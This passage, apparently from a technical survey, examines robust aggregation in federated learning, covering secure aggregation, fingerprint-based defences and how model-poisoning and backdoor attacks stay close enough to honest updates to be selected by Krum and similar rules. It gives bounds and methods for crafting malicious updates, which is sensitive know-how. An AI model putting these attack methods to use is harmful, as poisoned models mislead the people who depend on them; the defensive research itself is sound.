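Random projection shortens the vectors before the comparison. The server multiplies each update by the same random matrix, which turns d numbers into k. Zhang and colleagues fill the matrix with +1 and −1 at random and choose

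k ≥ (4 + 2η) log n / (ε² − ε³)

where ε is the tolerated relative error in a squared distance and a larger η makes larger errors less likely. The required k depends on the number of clients, not on the size of the model. With ε = 0.1 and η = 1, they use 1,599 dimensions for ten clients and 3,240 for 128.

On ordinary, unencrypted numbers, this projection usually takes more computation than it saves. Projecting ten updates takes 10 × 1,599 × d additions, while computing all the distances directly takes only 135 × d operations. The projection saves computation only above roughly 3,700 clients per round. A sparser projection takes less computation because it adds each parameter, with a random sign, to just one of the k sums.

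Projecting updates to very few dimensions makes the ranking less accurate. With k dimensions, the error in a projected squared distance has a relative standard deviation of about √(2/k), which is 3.5% for 1,599 dimensions and 45% for ten. When Tijani and colleagues projected to ten dimensions, the detection AUC on the smaller CIFAR-10 network fell from 0.99 to about 0.7, and up to 9% of the clients the server would have kept were malicious.

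### Why secure aggregation conflicts with distances

A server that can read individual updates can learn about the clients' training data. Han and colleagues reconstructed recognisable training images from unprotected gradients. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of all updates. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

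Suppose three clients hold the values 2, 3 and 7. Clients 1 and 2 agree on the mask 40, clients 1 and 3 on 15, and clients 2 and 3 on 60. They send

- 2 + 40 + 15 = 57
- 3 − 40 + 60 = 23
- 7 − 15 − 60 = −68

The sum is still 12 because every mask cancels. But the first two values now appear to be 34 apart instead of 1, so a distance ranking would be meaningless. Excluding a client also breaks the sum. If the server drops client 3, the other two uploads add up to 80 instead of 5, because the masks they share with client 3 remain.

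Even if the ranking is perfectly private, Krum exposes the selected client's parameters, because the server sends them to everyone as the next global model. Selecting more clients and averaging their parameters hides each client's own.

The server can avoid the conflict by using a rule that needs only sums. Tijani and colleagues point out that a series of secure averages can approximate the geometric median, but this approach no longer excludes whole clients. To rank clients, the system must compare and sort values that no one is allowed to see. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* why this is slow. The program's running time must not depend on the hidden values, so each comparison has to take as long as the slowest possible one. Fractions are also slow to compute with, so most systems convert parameters to integers.

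Among the schemes that Lesaignoux and colleagues list, BREA and ByzSecAgg run Multi-Krum-style selection on updates that clients have split into secret pieces. ShieldFL computes cosine similarity on encrypted updates, and SEAR processes updates inside protected hardware. Lesaignoux and colleagues instead address the threat of a dishonest server. Their server sees every update in plain form but must prove to outsiders that it excluded clients according to the published rule.

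### Computing distances on hidden updates

Zhang and colleagues use two servers that follow the protocol and do not collude. Each client splits every parameter into two random-looking numbers that add up to it and sends one to each server. A server can add and subtract these shares on its own, but multiplying two hidden values requires the servers to exchange data. A squared distance takes d multiplications, one per parameter, so these exchanges account for most of the overhead.

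With 32 clients, one round of Multi-Krum on ResNet-18, a network with 11 million parameters, took 10,814 seconds of preparation and 4,031 seconds of further computation, about four hours in total. The servers exchanged 16 terabytes.

Random projection is worthwhile here because it needs no multiplication of hidden values. Both servers generate the same matrix from a shared seed, and since its entries are +1 or −1, each server projects its shares by adding and subtracting. The servers need to exchange data only to compute distances between the short projected vectors. With 32 clients, the time fell to 132 seconds and the traffic to 3.7 gigabytes. The remaining time still grows with the size of the model, even though the projected vectors stay the same length, because much of it goes into handling the full-length shares.

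The stated error guarantee covers one pair of clients at a time. For ten clients, the probability that a given distance misses the 10% tolerance is at most 2 × 10^(−1.5), or 6.3%. Over all 45 pairs, these bounds add up to more than one, so they don't guarantee that the whole distance matrix is accurate. By the same formula with a larger η, about 3,300 dimensions would be enough to keep all 45 distances within 10% with at least 95% probability.

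In that case, the projection weakens Krum's protection only slightly. The selected client's true score is at most 1.1/0.9 times the best honest score. Putting this factor into Allouah and colleagues' proof raises κ from 8 to 9.2 for ten clients and f = 2.

To limit the harm from selection errors, Zhang and colleagues take any accepted update longer than the median and shorten it to the length of the shortest update in the round. A malicious client can exploit this by sending an update close to zero, which shrinks every accepted honest update above the median length to almost nothing.

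Han and colleagues try to reduce the overhead by masking updates instead of calculating on secret shares. Each client again sends one masked piece to each of two servers. The first server subtracts the average of its pieces from each one and forwards the results to the second, which looks for malicious clients. But if the second server does the same with its own pieces and adds the two sets together, the masks cancel, leaving each client's update minus the average update. That is enough to compute every distance exactly, but it also reveals how each client differs from the rest. The final weighted sum and the weights are public, so the second server can then work out the average update, and with it every individual update. As described, the protocol reduces overhead by giving up the privacy it is meant to provide.

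### Comparing compressed summaries

A server can compare a few statistics about each update instead of the full updates. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses the effects of lossy compression, which saves space by storing approximate values. Many federated systems already compress uploads this way. A poisoned update may compress differently from an honest one.

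Their method, CRAFT, has four steps.

1. The server decompresses the uploads and rescales each parameter by its median and typical spread across the clients.
2. It compresses and decompresses each rescaled update again and records five numbers: the relative error, the mean squared error, the change in direction, the change in the share of near-zero values, and the compression ratio. These form the update's footprint.
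3. It finds the client whose footprint has a majority of all footprints within the smallest radius. This client becomes the centre.
4. It gives each client the weight 1/(1 + (2x)⁴), where x is the distance from the centre divided by that radius, and takes a weighted median for each parameter.

A client at half the majority radius gets a weight of 0.5, one at the full radius gets 0.06, and one at three times the radius gets less than 0.001. The server does not need to know the number of malicious clients, f, only that most clients are honest.

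Shome and Eiers tested CRAFT with nine malicious clients out of 25 and similar data across clients, using six attacks on each of three datasets. CRAFT had the highest accuracy in seven of the 18 cases and came within 1.7 percentage points of the best rule in the others. Krum was much less reliable, partly because some of these attacks are designed to produce updates close to honest ones. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 57% down to 10%, the same as random guessing.

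Comparing five numbers per client takes less than 0.3 milliseconds, but computing them takes longer. On CIFAR-10, a round took 1.35 seconds of server time, compared with 0.40 seconds for averaging compressed updates. The method also still conflicts with secure aggregation, because the server decompresses each client's update. Shome and Eiers rule out having clients compute their own footprints because a malicious client could report false ones.

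### Comparing what the models compute

Tijani and colleagues compare clients by their models' outputs. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A client's logit fingerprint records how its model responds to artificial inputs.

1. The client generates ten random images for each class. All clients start from the same ones.
2. It adjusts each image over 1,000 steps to raise its own model's logit for the assigned class as far as possible.
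3. It feeds the adjusted images back into the model and averages the logits over the ten images for each class.

With ten classes, the result is a table of 100 numbers, which takes 400 bytes regardless of model size. The server applies Krum, Multi-Krum or Bulyan to the distances between these tables and then combines the selected clients' parameters as usual.

All three versions limited all eleven attacks to success rates of at most 17.4%. On identical updates under the nine-pixel trigger, the fingerprints' detection AUC was between 0.988 and 1.000, always within 0.006 of the AUC for the full parameters. A hundred outputs therefore detected attackers about as well as up to 4.9 million parameters did, at least when the attackers ignored the defence.

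For ResNet-9, the fingerprint is 49,090 times shorter than the parameter vector, but selection was only 8.2 times faster because fixed overheads take up most of the time at this scale. The server saves 0.21 seconds per round, while each client spends another 18.8 seconds adjusting images, 78% as long as its training takes. For the smallest network, the adjustment takes more than twice as long as training. Using 100 steps instead of 1,000 would cut the adjustment time to about a tenth, and earlier trials on the two smaller networks found similar results with 100. Speed is therefore a poor reason to use fingerprints on models of this size. Fingerprints could also compare models with different architectures, for which parameter distance is undefined, but how to average such models remains unsolved.

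The costs of the different approaches come from different machines and models, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Approach | Can a server read individual updates? | Test | Measured cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances on secret shares | Only if the two servers collude | 8 clients, 11 million parameters | 931 seconds and 911 GB between servers |
| The same, after random projection | Only if the two servers collude | 8 clients, 11 million parameters | 25 seconds and 0.27 GB between servers |
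| Compression footprints | Yes | 25 clients, small CIFAR-10 network | 0.95 extra seconds on the server |
| Logit fingerprints | Yes, for the final average | 10 clients, 4.9 million parameters | 18.8 extra seconds on each client |

Fingerprints could in principle work with secure aggregation. Clients would send their fingerprints openly, the server would choose several clients, and only those would add up their masked updates. But the server could no longer check that a fingerprint matches the masked update, so a malicious client could train one model honestly, report its fingerprint and upload a poisoned model. Tijani and colleagues leave forged fingerprints to future work. Preventing them would require a cryptographic proof that the client computed the fingerprint from the update it uploaded. The proof would have to cover all 1,000 adjustment steps or a substitute that requires less computation.

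## How can malicious clients stay close enough to be selected?

The malicious clients in the October 2026 benchmark trained on poisoned data and uploaded the resulting updates regardless of how far they were from the other clients' updates. Because the ranking measures only distance and not an update's effect on the model, an attacker who expects it can work out how far an update can be from the honest clients' updates and still be selected, then submit a harmful one within that limit.

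### How much room does the ranking leave?

In the noise model, with common direction g and total noise variance s², a vector near g scores well, and colluders gain further by sending identical vectors. Suppose f malicious clients all send the same vector, at distance x from g. Under Krum, each fills f − 1 places on its list with partners at distance zero and the other n − 2f − 1 with honest clients at squared distance s² + x². An honest client fills all its n − f − 2 places at 2s² each. The malicious clients therefore rank first if

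x < s√((n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1))

The same comparison for plain total distance gives

x < s√(2(n − f − 1)²/(n − 2f)² − 1)

| Malicious clients | Limit under Krum | Limit under plain total distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 1.18s | 1.31s |
| 3 of 10 | 1.53s | 1.87s |
| 10 of 50 | 1.27s | 1.54s |
| 12 of 51 | 1.36s | 1.72s |
| 11 of 25 | 3.32s | 6.05s |

An attacker can estimate g without seeing the honest updates, by training honestly on the data of the f malicious clients and averaging the resulting updates. This average lies about s/√f from g. With two malicious clients out of ten, the error lowers the bias that Krum tolerates from 1.18s to 0.95s. With 12 out of 51, the tolerated bias falls only from 1.36s to 1.33s.

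A bias much smaller than these limits can still do harm because it points the same way in every round. If the server selects an update with a bias of 0.2s each time, the biases add up to 20s over 100 rounds, while the random noise of honest updates partly cancels and adds up to only about 10s. As the model drifts away from a good solution, g grows and points back towards that solution. The drift stops when g and the bias cancel, leaving training stalled short of the solution.

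### Small shifts in every parameter

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed how much damage malicious clients can do while staying within the variance of honest clients. The malicious clients all send the estimated honest mean, with each parameter shifted by z times that parameter's standard deviation. Across all parameters, the shift has length zs, so z can be compared directly with the limits in the table.

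The first experiment applied such shifts to every client, with no defence, to measure their effect on the model. The effect on the global model is the same if Krum selects a malicious client in every round.

| Shift z | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

They then made 20% of the clients malicious, with z = 1 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with a trimmed mean and 28% with plain averaging. These drops must be relative, since accuracy started at 59.6%. Krum therefore ended at about 20%, almost the same as when every client was shifted, so it was probably selecting a malicious client in nearly every round. Averaging did best because the honest clients diluted the shift, though a single large update would still have defeated it.

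On MNIST, with 12 of 51 clients malicious, Krum also selected malicious clients at z = 1.5, above the noise model's limit of 1.36. The noise model treats all honest clients as equally far from the malicious vector, but real distances vary, and Krum counts only the shortest ones.

Backdoors needed even smaller shifts. With 12 of 51 clients malicious and shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations per parameter, a pattern in the corner of CIFAR-10 images made the model give the attacker's chosen answer 95.1% of the time under Krum and 84.3% under Bulyan, compared with 7.3% under plain averaging. By the noise model, a malicious client's Krum score at this distance is less than half of an honest client's, and Krum favors low scores. Moderately stricter filtering would therefore not have helped, because the malicious clients looked like the best ones in the round.

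### The same distance in a worse direction

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, chose the direction deliberately. Their attack on Krum moves every parameter against the direction in which honest training would change it, as far as Krum will accept. They prove that the malicious model's distance from the previous global model is at most

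√(S/(n − 2f − 1)) + L

where S is the lowest score an honest client would get if it counted only honest peers, and L is the length of the longest honest update. The first term limits the distance to the nearest honest client on the malicious client's list, and the second limits that client's distance from the previous global model.

With 20 of 100 clients malicious, the attack, which fits its updates to Krum, raised a neural network's error on MNIST under that rule from 11% to 75%, even though the attacker knew only the malicious clients' data and models. When the attacker could see every client's model, the error reached 77%. Label flipping, an ordinary form of data poisoning, left it at 10%. The attack also raised the error of logistic regression under Krum from 14% to 72%, although the tested rules have theoretical error guarantees for this simple model. Such guarantees describe how the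 error scales but leave out constant factors, which can be large.

The clients in these experiments had heterogeneous data, with half of each class's examples going to a tenth of the clients. This spreads the honest models apart, so a malicious model can be farther from them and still be selected. In later tests on similar CIFAR-10 data, the same attack reduced Krum's accuracy by 21.8 percentage points, about half the reduction from a better-optimised attack.

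*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) explained why limiting distance isn't enough. A training step reduces the error only if it points in roughly the same direction as g, meaning their inner product is positive. If g is short, a result can be close to it and still point the opposite way.

In an example with a single parameter, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious clients each send −0.1. With f = 3, Krum scores each client by its summed squared distance to its four nearest peers and selects the lowest score. A malicious client's nearest peers are its two partners and the honest clients at 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the client at 0. Krum therefore selects −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.22. Total distance to all peers would select 0.02, the median, and total squared distance would select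 0.14, the value closest to the mean of all nine. In this example, counting only the nearest peers favours a small, tight group.

The reversed vector −εg lies (1 + ε)‖g‖ from g. For ε = 0.1 and two malicious clients out of ten, it is within Krum's limit once ‖g‖ falls below 1.07s. With 11 malicious clients out of 25, it is within the limit even when g is three times as long as the noise. Xie and colleagues used 11 of 25 on CIFAR-10, the most that Krum's condition allows, and training failed when ε was small. Krum rejected long reversed vectors, which explains why it had done well in Blanchard and colleagues' test with a reversed vector. This does not contradict Krum's resilience proof, which does not cover gradients this short relative to the noise.

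### Staying inside the honest group

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) presents two attacks for an attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses. Both push an update away from the honest mean in a chosen direction until it reaches a limit set by the honest updates.

- **Min-Max:** the malicious update's largest distance to any honest update is at most the largest distance between two honest ones.
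- **Min-Sum:** its summed squared distance to the honest updates is at most the largest such sum for any honest client.

Min-Max rules out separation because it keeps the distance between a malicious update and any honest one at or below Δ, the largest distance between two honest updates. Min-Sum matters more for total-distance rankings because it limits the sum of squared distances, which is close to the summed distance that the server ranks. Ranking updates by their summed squared distances to the honest updates is the same as ranking them by distance from the honest mean, so the Min-Sum limit means that the malicious update is no farther from that mean than the farthest honest update is.

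If all the malicious clients send this same update, they are certain to outrank that farthest honest client under squared total distance, because they add nothing to each other's scores but each adds to the honest client's. A server that keeps n − f clients therefore always selects at least one malicious client, however the honest updates are distributed.

The result is worse in the noise model. With ten clients, two of them malicious, a Min-Sum update can have a squared distance of 1.75s² from every honest client, compared with 2s² between honest clients. The malicious clients then rank first and second under all three scores.

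| Score | Malicious client | Honest client |
|---|---|---|
| Plain total distance | 10.6s | 12.5s |
| Squared total distance | 14s² | 17.5s² |
| Krum | 8.75s² | 11.5s² |

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested several rules related to total distance, but not total distance itself. In their CIFAR-10 tests, clients held similar data and ten of the 50 were malicious. When the attacker could see the honest updates, the attacks reduced accuracy by the following percentage points.

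| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Small shifts | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Attack fitted to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 65.5% | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

The fitted attack reduced Krum to 9.9% accuracy, no better than guessing. Hiding the honest updates from the attacker barely helped. Min-Sum still lowered Krum's accuracy by 30.2 points, and the fitted attack lowered it by 43.1. Drawing only ten of the 50 clients in each round helped more, reducing the accuracy lost to the fitted attack to 34.0 points for Krum and 22.2 for Multi-Krum. Many of those rounds included few malicious clients.

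The direction of the malicious shift mattered as much as the limit on it. On MNIST, an attack fitted to Krum lowered accuracy by 24.1 points in one direction and raised it by 4.7 points in another. On a dataset of shopping records, the small-shift attack raised Krum's accuracy by 15.8 points. A likely reason is that the malicious update was built around an average of many honest updates, so it had less noise than the single honest update Krum would otherwise have chosen.

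*DISBELIEVE* (Joshi, Upadhya and colleagues, 2023) uses training to find the harmful direction. The attacker averages the malicious clients' honestly trained models, then trains the result to increase the classification error. Its distance from that average may not exceed the largest distance between any two of the honestly trained models. For attacks on gradients, the limit is the smallest such distance. In the noise model, both limits put the malicious update about 1.5s from g. At that distance, Krum would score honest and malicious clients equally if three of ten clients were malicious.

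The experiments used three sets of medical images and CIFAR-10. Joshi and colleagues measured the classifier's AUC, which is how well it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, with 0.5 being chance. This AUC is different from the detection AUC used for client rankings. DOS, the second defence in the table, gives less weight to clients whose Euclidean and cosine distances to the others are unusual.

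| Images | Malicious clients | Krum | DOS | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 4 of 10 | 0.70 → 0.51 | 0.72 → 0.52 | 0.75 → 0.70 |
| Chest X-rays | 4 of 10 | 0.70 → 0.43 | 0.71 → 0.44 | 0.71 → 0.52 |
| Breast tissue | 3 of 10 | 0.83 → 0.50 | 0.81 → 0.50 | 0.78 → 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 10 | 0.81 → 0.50 | 0.83 → 0.50 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

Accuracy under both distance-based defences fell to about chance on every dataset. The first two rows use four malicious clients out of ten, more than the three that Krum's proof allows, so only the last two rows show Krum failing within its stated limits. The trimmed mean did much better on three of the four datasets, but that doesn't make it safe, because it lost 45.8 points to an attack tailored to it.

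### When similarity is the warning sign

Identical updates help colluders in a distance ranking, but they are also suspicious, because two honest clients are about √2 s apart and independent training is very unlikely to bring them much closer. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, describes FoolsGold, a defence that treats such closeness as evidence of collusion. FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over the rounds and compares these sums using cosine similarity. The higher a client's greatest similarity to any other client, the less weight it gets. A correction protects honest clients that happen to resemble a colluder.

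FoolsGold doesn't require a value for f, and it becomes more reliable as the number of colluders grows. On MNIST it withstood an attack by 990 false clients when only ten clients were honest. Multi-Krum did especially poorly in a related test where each of ten honest clients held images of a single digit and the false clients all relabelled 1s as 7s. It removed honest clients because their updates were so spread out and the false ones were so similar.

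The two principles conflict most when honest clients agree strongly. In the noise model, the expected cosine between two honest updates is about ‖g‖²/(‖g‖² + s²). If g is three times as long as the noise, as it may be early in training on similar data, the cosine is 0.9. A distance ranking would then correctly identify the honest clients as a tight group, while a similarity penalty might penalize them for it. If g is a third as long as the noise, the cosine is 0.1, and identical malicious updates stand out. Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold kept attack success below 1% even when all clients had similar data, because random variation in training still separated the honest updates. That figure doesn't measure how much weight the honest clients lost.

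FoolsGold has the opposite weakness to a distance ranking because it does worst against a lone attacker, who has no partner to resemble. Fung and colleagues combined it with Multi-Krum, set to f = 1, and stopped a group of five colluders and a lone attacker in the same run, while each defence alone missed either the group or the lone attacker. Colluders can also make their updates less alike, and Fung and colleagues acknowledge that enough false clients, each sending poison only occasionally, could defeat FoolsGold. False clients that leave and rejoin under new names may also prevent the server from linking their past updates.

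Combining the two principles should nevertheless leave colluders less room. Suppose a rule required malicious clients to be at least as far from each other as honest clients are from each other, and no farther than that from the honest clients. In the noise model, most of the colluders' allowed distance from honest clients would then have to come from their differences from each other. The bias they share could be at most s/√f, or 0.71s for two colluders and 0.32s for ten. Each colluder would have to be less harmful as their number grew, whereas under Krum and total distance each can be more harmful. This calculation only limits a shared bias, and it assumes that the server knows how far apart honest clients should be.

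### When malicious clients are the majority

A rule that uses only the uploads needs some assumption about the honest clients to work. If five clients send values near 0 and five send values near 1, the server receives the same ten numbers whichever group is honest. Both Fang and colleagues and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore limit their attackers to fewer than half the clients.

Ranking by total distance fails even when only half the clients are malicious. Suppose five of ten clients send the same malicious vector, at distance D from every honest client. Each malicious client scores 5D. Each honest client scores 5D plus its distances to the other four honest clients, which are above zero because honest updates are noisy. The malicious clients therefore rank first whatever D is. If more than half the clients are malicious, the gap in scores grows with D, so a more extreme update increases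 their advantage.

FoolsGold can tolerate a malicious majority because it relies on honest updates differing from one another more than malicious ones do, rather than on most clients being honest. It also needs at least one honest client with correctly labelled data for every class. If colluding clients make their updates look as diverse as the honest ones, a malicious majority becomes a problem again.

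### Defences tested against informed attackers

A defence could check an update's effect on the model instead of its distance from other updates. Fang and colleagues tested a filter that removes models that increase the error on data held by the server. It worked in some cases, but not against their attack on Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr later defeated a version built on the trimmed mean, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.8% to 10.5%. The filter scores each client by how much the combined model changes when that client is left out. If the trimmed mean already removes extreme updates, leaving out any one client makes little difference, so all the clients get similar scores.

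In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own defence, divide-and-conquer, the server looks for a direction that many malicious updates share. It samples some of the parameters, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, and removes the clients whose updates lie farthest along it. It repeats this with different samples and averages the updates from the clients it never removed.

Under the noise model, this method can work where distances fail because identical updates add up along one direction, while honest noise is spread across many. If f identical updates lie D from the honest mean, they add f(n − f)D²/n to the summed squared deviations along their common direction. Independent honest noise in many dimensions adds only about s² along any one direction. With ten malicious clients out of 50, the malicious updates add 8D², so their shared bias stands out once D exceeds about 0.35s. Krum would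 accept the same updates at up to 1.27s. With two malicious clients out of ten, they add only 1.6D² and the threshold rises to 0.79s, so the method should be less effective in rounds with few clients.

In the CIFAR-10 tests where clients had similar data, the worst attack lowered accuracy by 6.1 points under divide-and-conquer, compared with 36.8 points under the best earlier rule. With a different network, the losses were 6.3 and 32.5 points. The attacks included one designed against divide-and-conquer, so this is stronger evidence than a test using only attacks built for other rules. But the server still has to know the number of malicious clients, and the theoretical guarantee assumes identically distributed data. On handwriting data divided by writer, the improvement was clearest when the attacker could not see the honest updates.

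Attacks have continued to improve since then. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) fits a separate attack to each robust rule and reports breaking the leading ones. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduces an attack called Trapsetter, which lowered test accuracy by 8 to 10% more than earlier attacks did, and concludes that existing defences should not be considered secure.

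CRAFT, a newer defence from Shome and Eiers, performed well against attacks that keep updates close to honest ones. An attacker who chooses updates with ordinary compression footprints would be a harder test.

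## What happens when honest clients hold different data?

A hospital that treats mostly children, or a phone whose owner writes in a minority language, can train as instructed and still upload parameters far from everyone else's. Ranking by distance treats such a client like an attacker, which can ruin the model even when no client is malicious. Some error is unavoidable for any rule that uses only the uploads.

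### Differences that larger batches do not remove

The noise model gave all honest clients the same expected update, g. If each honest client instead has its own, gᵢ, the expected squared distance between two of them becomes

E‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² = 2s² + ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²

Larger batches shrink 2s² but leave the second term unchanged, because it comes from the difference between the clients' data distributions. Two clients with unlimited data and exact gradients would still be ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖ apart.

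This term helps malicious clients. Let ḡ be the mean of the honest clients' expected updates, and suppose a malicious client's update has expected value ḡ + b and the same noise as an honest client's. With many honest clients, the malicious client's average squared distance from them is smaller than honest client i's whenever ‖b‖ is less than ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖. A malicious client therefore ranks above an honest client if poisoning shifts its update away from ḡ less than unusual data shift the honest client's.

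Label skew can make the term large. In the last layer of a classifier, each class has a bias, a number added to its score. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example's gradient for these biases is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. An untrained network predicts nearly the same probabilities for every image, so subtracting one client's average gradient from another's nearly cancels the probabilities and leaves the difference between the clients' class proportions. If each client holds only one class and the two classes differ, this difference has length √2, regardless of batch size.

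A similar calculation covers all the parameters if each client takes one step and clients differ only in their class proportions. A client's expected update is then a weighted average of the updates that each class alone would produce. Let H² be the variance of those class updates around their mean, weighted by class frequency. If the proportions follow a Dirichlet distribution with α defined as Hsu and colleagues define it, the average over pairs of clients is

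E‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² = 2H²/(α + 1)

This is 2H² when every client has a single class, 1.33H² at α = 0.5, 0.33H² at α = 5 and 0.02H² at α = 100. Because papers scale α differently, the heterogeneity term can differ fourfold between two experiments labelled "0.5". If differences between classes account for half the variance of single-example gradients, the heterogeneity term at α = 0.5 is more than ten times the noise term for batches of 32.

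Longer local training also increases the term. As long as the gradients barely change, the term grows as K² over K steps, but the noise from random batches grows only as K. Honest clients with unusual data therefore stand out more, and so do poisoned clients.

The growth stops as each client approaches the best model for its own data. If two clients have quadratic errors with the same curvature μ and take steps of size η, the distance between their expected parameters after K steps is (1 − (1 − ημ)ᴷ) times the distance between their optima. With ημ = 0.01, this factor is 1% after one step, 63% after 100 and almost 100% after 1,000.

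### Ten clients on a line

Suppose ten clients train a single parameter. Six honest clients have common data and send values close to 0. Two honest clients with rare data send 5 and 5.2, and two malicious clients both send −1.5.

| Clients | Values | Total-distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, common data | −0.1 and 0.1 | 15.0 |
| Honest, common data | −0.3 and 0.3 | 15.4 |
| Honest, common data | −0.5 and 0.5 | 16.2 |
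| Malicious | −1.5 and −1.5 | 22.2 |
| Honest, rare data | 5 | 43.2 |
| Honest, rare data | 5.2 | 44.8 |

Suppose the server knows that two of the ten clients are malicious, but not which two, and keeps the eight with the smallest summed distances. It then keeps both malicious clients and rejects both honest clients with rare data. The average of the selected values is −0.375, while the honest mean is 1.275. The plain average of all ten values is 0.72, so the error is about three times as large with the defence as without it.

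Switching to squared total distance, the nearest-neighbour score with a single sort, or minimum-diameter averaging would not help, because all three select the same eight clients. Keeping only six clients would exclude the malicious ones, but the result would be 0 and the rare data would still have no influence.

The same clients will probably be excluded again in the next round, because the global model has learned nothing from their data and their training still pushes it strongly in the same direction. Clients whose data the model already fits make smaller changes, so their parameters stay near the centre.

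### Failure without an attacker

Selection can fail even if every client is honest. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give an example in which an odd number of clients each send −1 or +1, split as evenly as possible. With eleven clients, six send −1 and five send +1, so the mean is −0.09. The total distance is 10 for a client at −1 and 12 for a client at +1. Total distance therefore selects −1, as do Krum and the coordinate-wise and geometric medians. The one extra client at −1 decides the result, and no client could have represented the group, because none sent a value near the mean.

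They then tested this on MNIST with no malicious clients. They removed images until each digit had about half as many as the one before, which made the largest class about 500 times the size of the smallest. They sorted the remaining images by digit and gave each client one block of equal size. With the 24 clients listed in their appendix, these proportions leave about twelve clients with only the most common digit, six with only the second most common and three with only the third. The last three share the other seven digits.

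| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, images sorted by digit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |

The 89.9% accuracy was measured on test images that were as unbalanced as the training images. The three most common digits make up about 88% of the test images, so a model that recognised only those three would score almost as well. The same model would score 30% on a test with equal numbers of each digit. Karimireddy and colleagues likewise conclude that models trained with the robust rules learned only the two or three most common classes.

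This experiment is also relevant to total distance, because with f = 0 Krum's score covers 22 of the other 23 clients and is almost the same as total squared distance. A simple calculation gives a similar result for unsquared distance. Suppose that clients with the same digit send identical updates and that all other pairs are at distance 1. A client with the most common digit then has a total distance of 12, one with the second most common has 18, and one with the third has 21. If the server keeps 18 clients to allow for six malicious ones, it takes all of them from the two most common digits and never uses updates from clients with the other eight.

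Krum can fail in a similar way even when clients hold similar data, if each client computes its gradient from a single example. Larger batches solve that problem, but Karimireddy and colleagues point out that they don't solve it when clients hold different classes, because larger batches don't make those clients' gradients more alike. The heterogeneity term predicts this result.

### Copying an honest client

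An attacker can exploit heterogeneity without sending an unusual update. In the mimic attack, also introduced by Karimireddy and colleagues, every malicious client copies the same honest client. The malicious clients first use about one pass over the data to estimate the direction in which honest updates vary most, then copy the client whose update lies farthest along it.

If five of 25 clients are malicious and all copy one honest client's update, that update appears six times. Suppose all differing updates are at distance 1 from each other. The copied client's total distance is then 19, compared with 24 for any other honest client. Krum counts only the 18 nearest peers, so the corresponding scores are 13 and 18. Both rules would select the copied update in every round, and the model would learn only from that client's data.

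On MNIST with equally common digits, sorted by class, the attack reduced Krum's accuracy to 37.3%, while plain averaging reached 92.7%. When clients held similar data, Krum reached 90.4% under the same attack, because any honest client then represented the others reasonably well. Counting the malicious clients admitted reveals little about this kind of damage, because the selected update came from an honest client.

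### Why some error is unavoidable

In the example of ten clients on a line, the clients at 5 and 5.2 could instead be malicious, and the two at −1.5 could be honest clients with rare data. The server would receive the same ten numbers, but the honest mean would be −0.375, so the selection that failed before would give exactly the right answer. No rule can return both honest means, 1.275 and −0.375, from the same input, so every rule must be wrong by at least 0.825 in one of the two cases.

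Cambus and colleagues use the same exchange of roles to show what a rule must do to guarantee a result within the range of the honest values. Because any two clients could be malicious, the result here must be between −0.5 and 0.5. A rule with this guarantee could therefore never return the true honest mean of 1.275.

Karimireddy and colleagues turn this ambiguity into a lower bound. They assume that, at every parameter setting, the honest clients' gradients have an average squared distance of at most ζ² from their mean. For any training algorithm, some set of client error functions satisfies this assumption and leaves the honest clients' average error with an expected squared gradient of at least

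(f/n) × ζ²/4

A squared gradient of zero would mean that training had reached an optimum. Their proof compares two situations with a single parameter x.

- All n clients are honest. For n − f of them the error is μx²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. For the other f it is μx²/2 − ax, with a = ζ√(n/f), which is lowest at x = a/μ. The average error is lowest at x = (f/n)a/μ.
- The first n − f clients have the same errors as before, but the other f are malicious and behave as if their error were μx²/2 − ax. The honest clients' average error is now lowest at x = 0.

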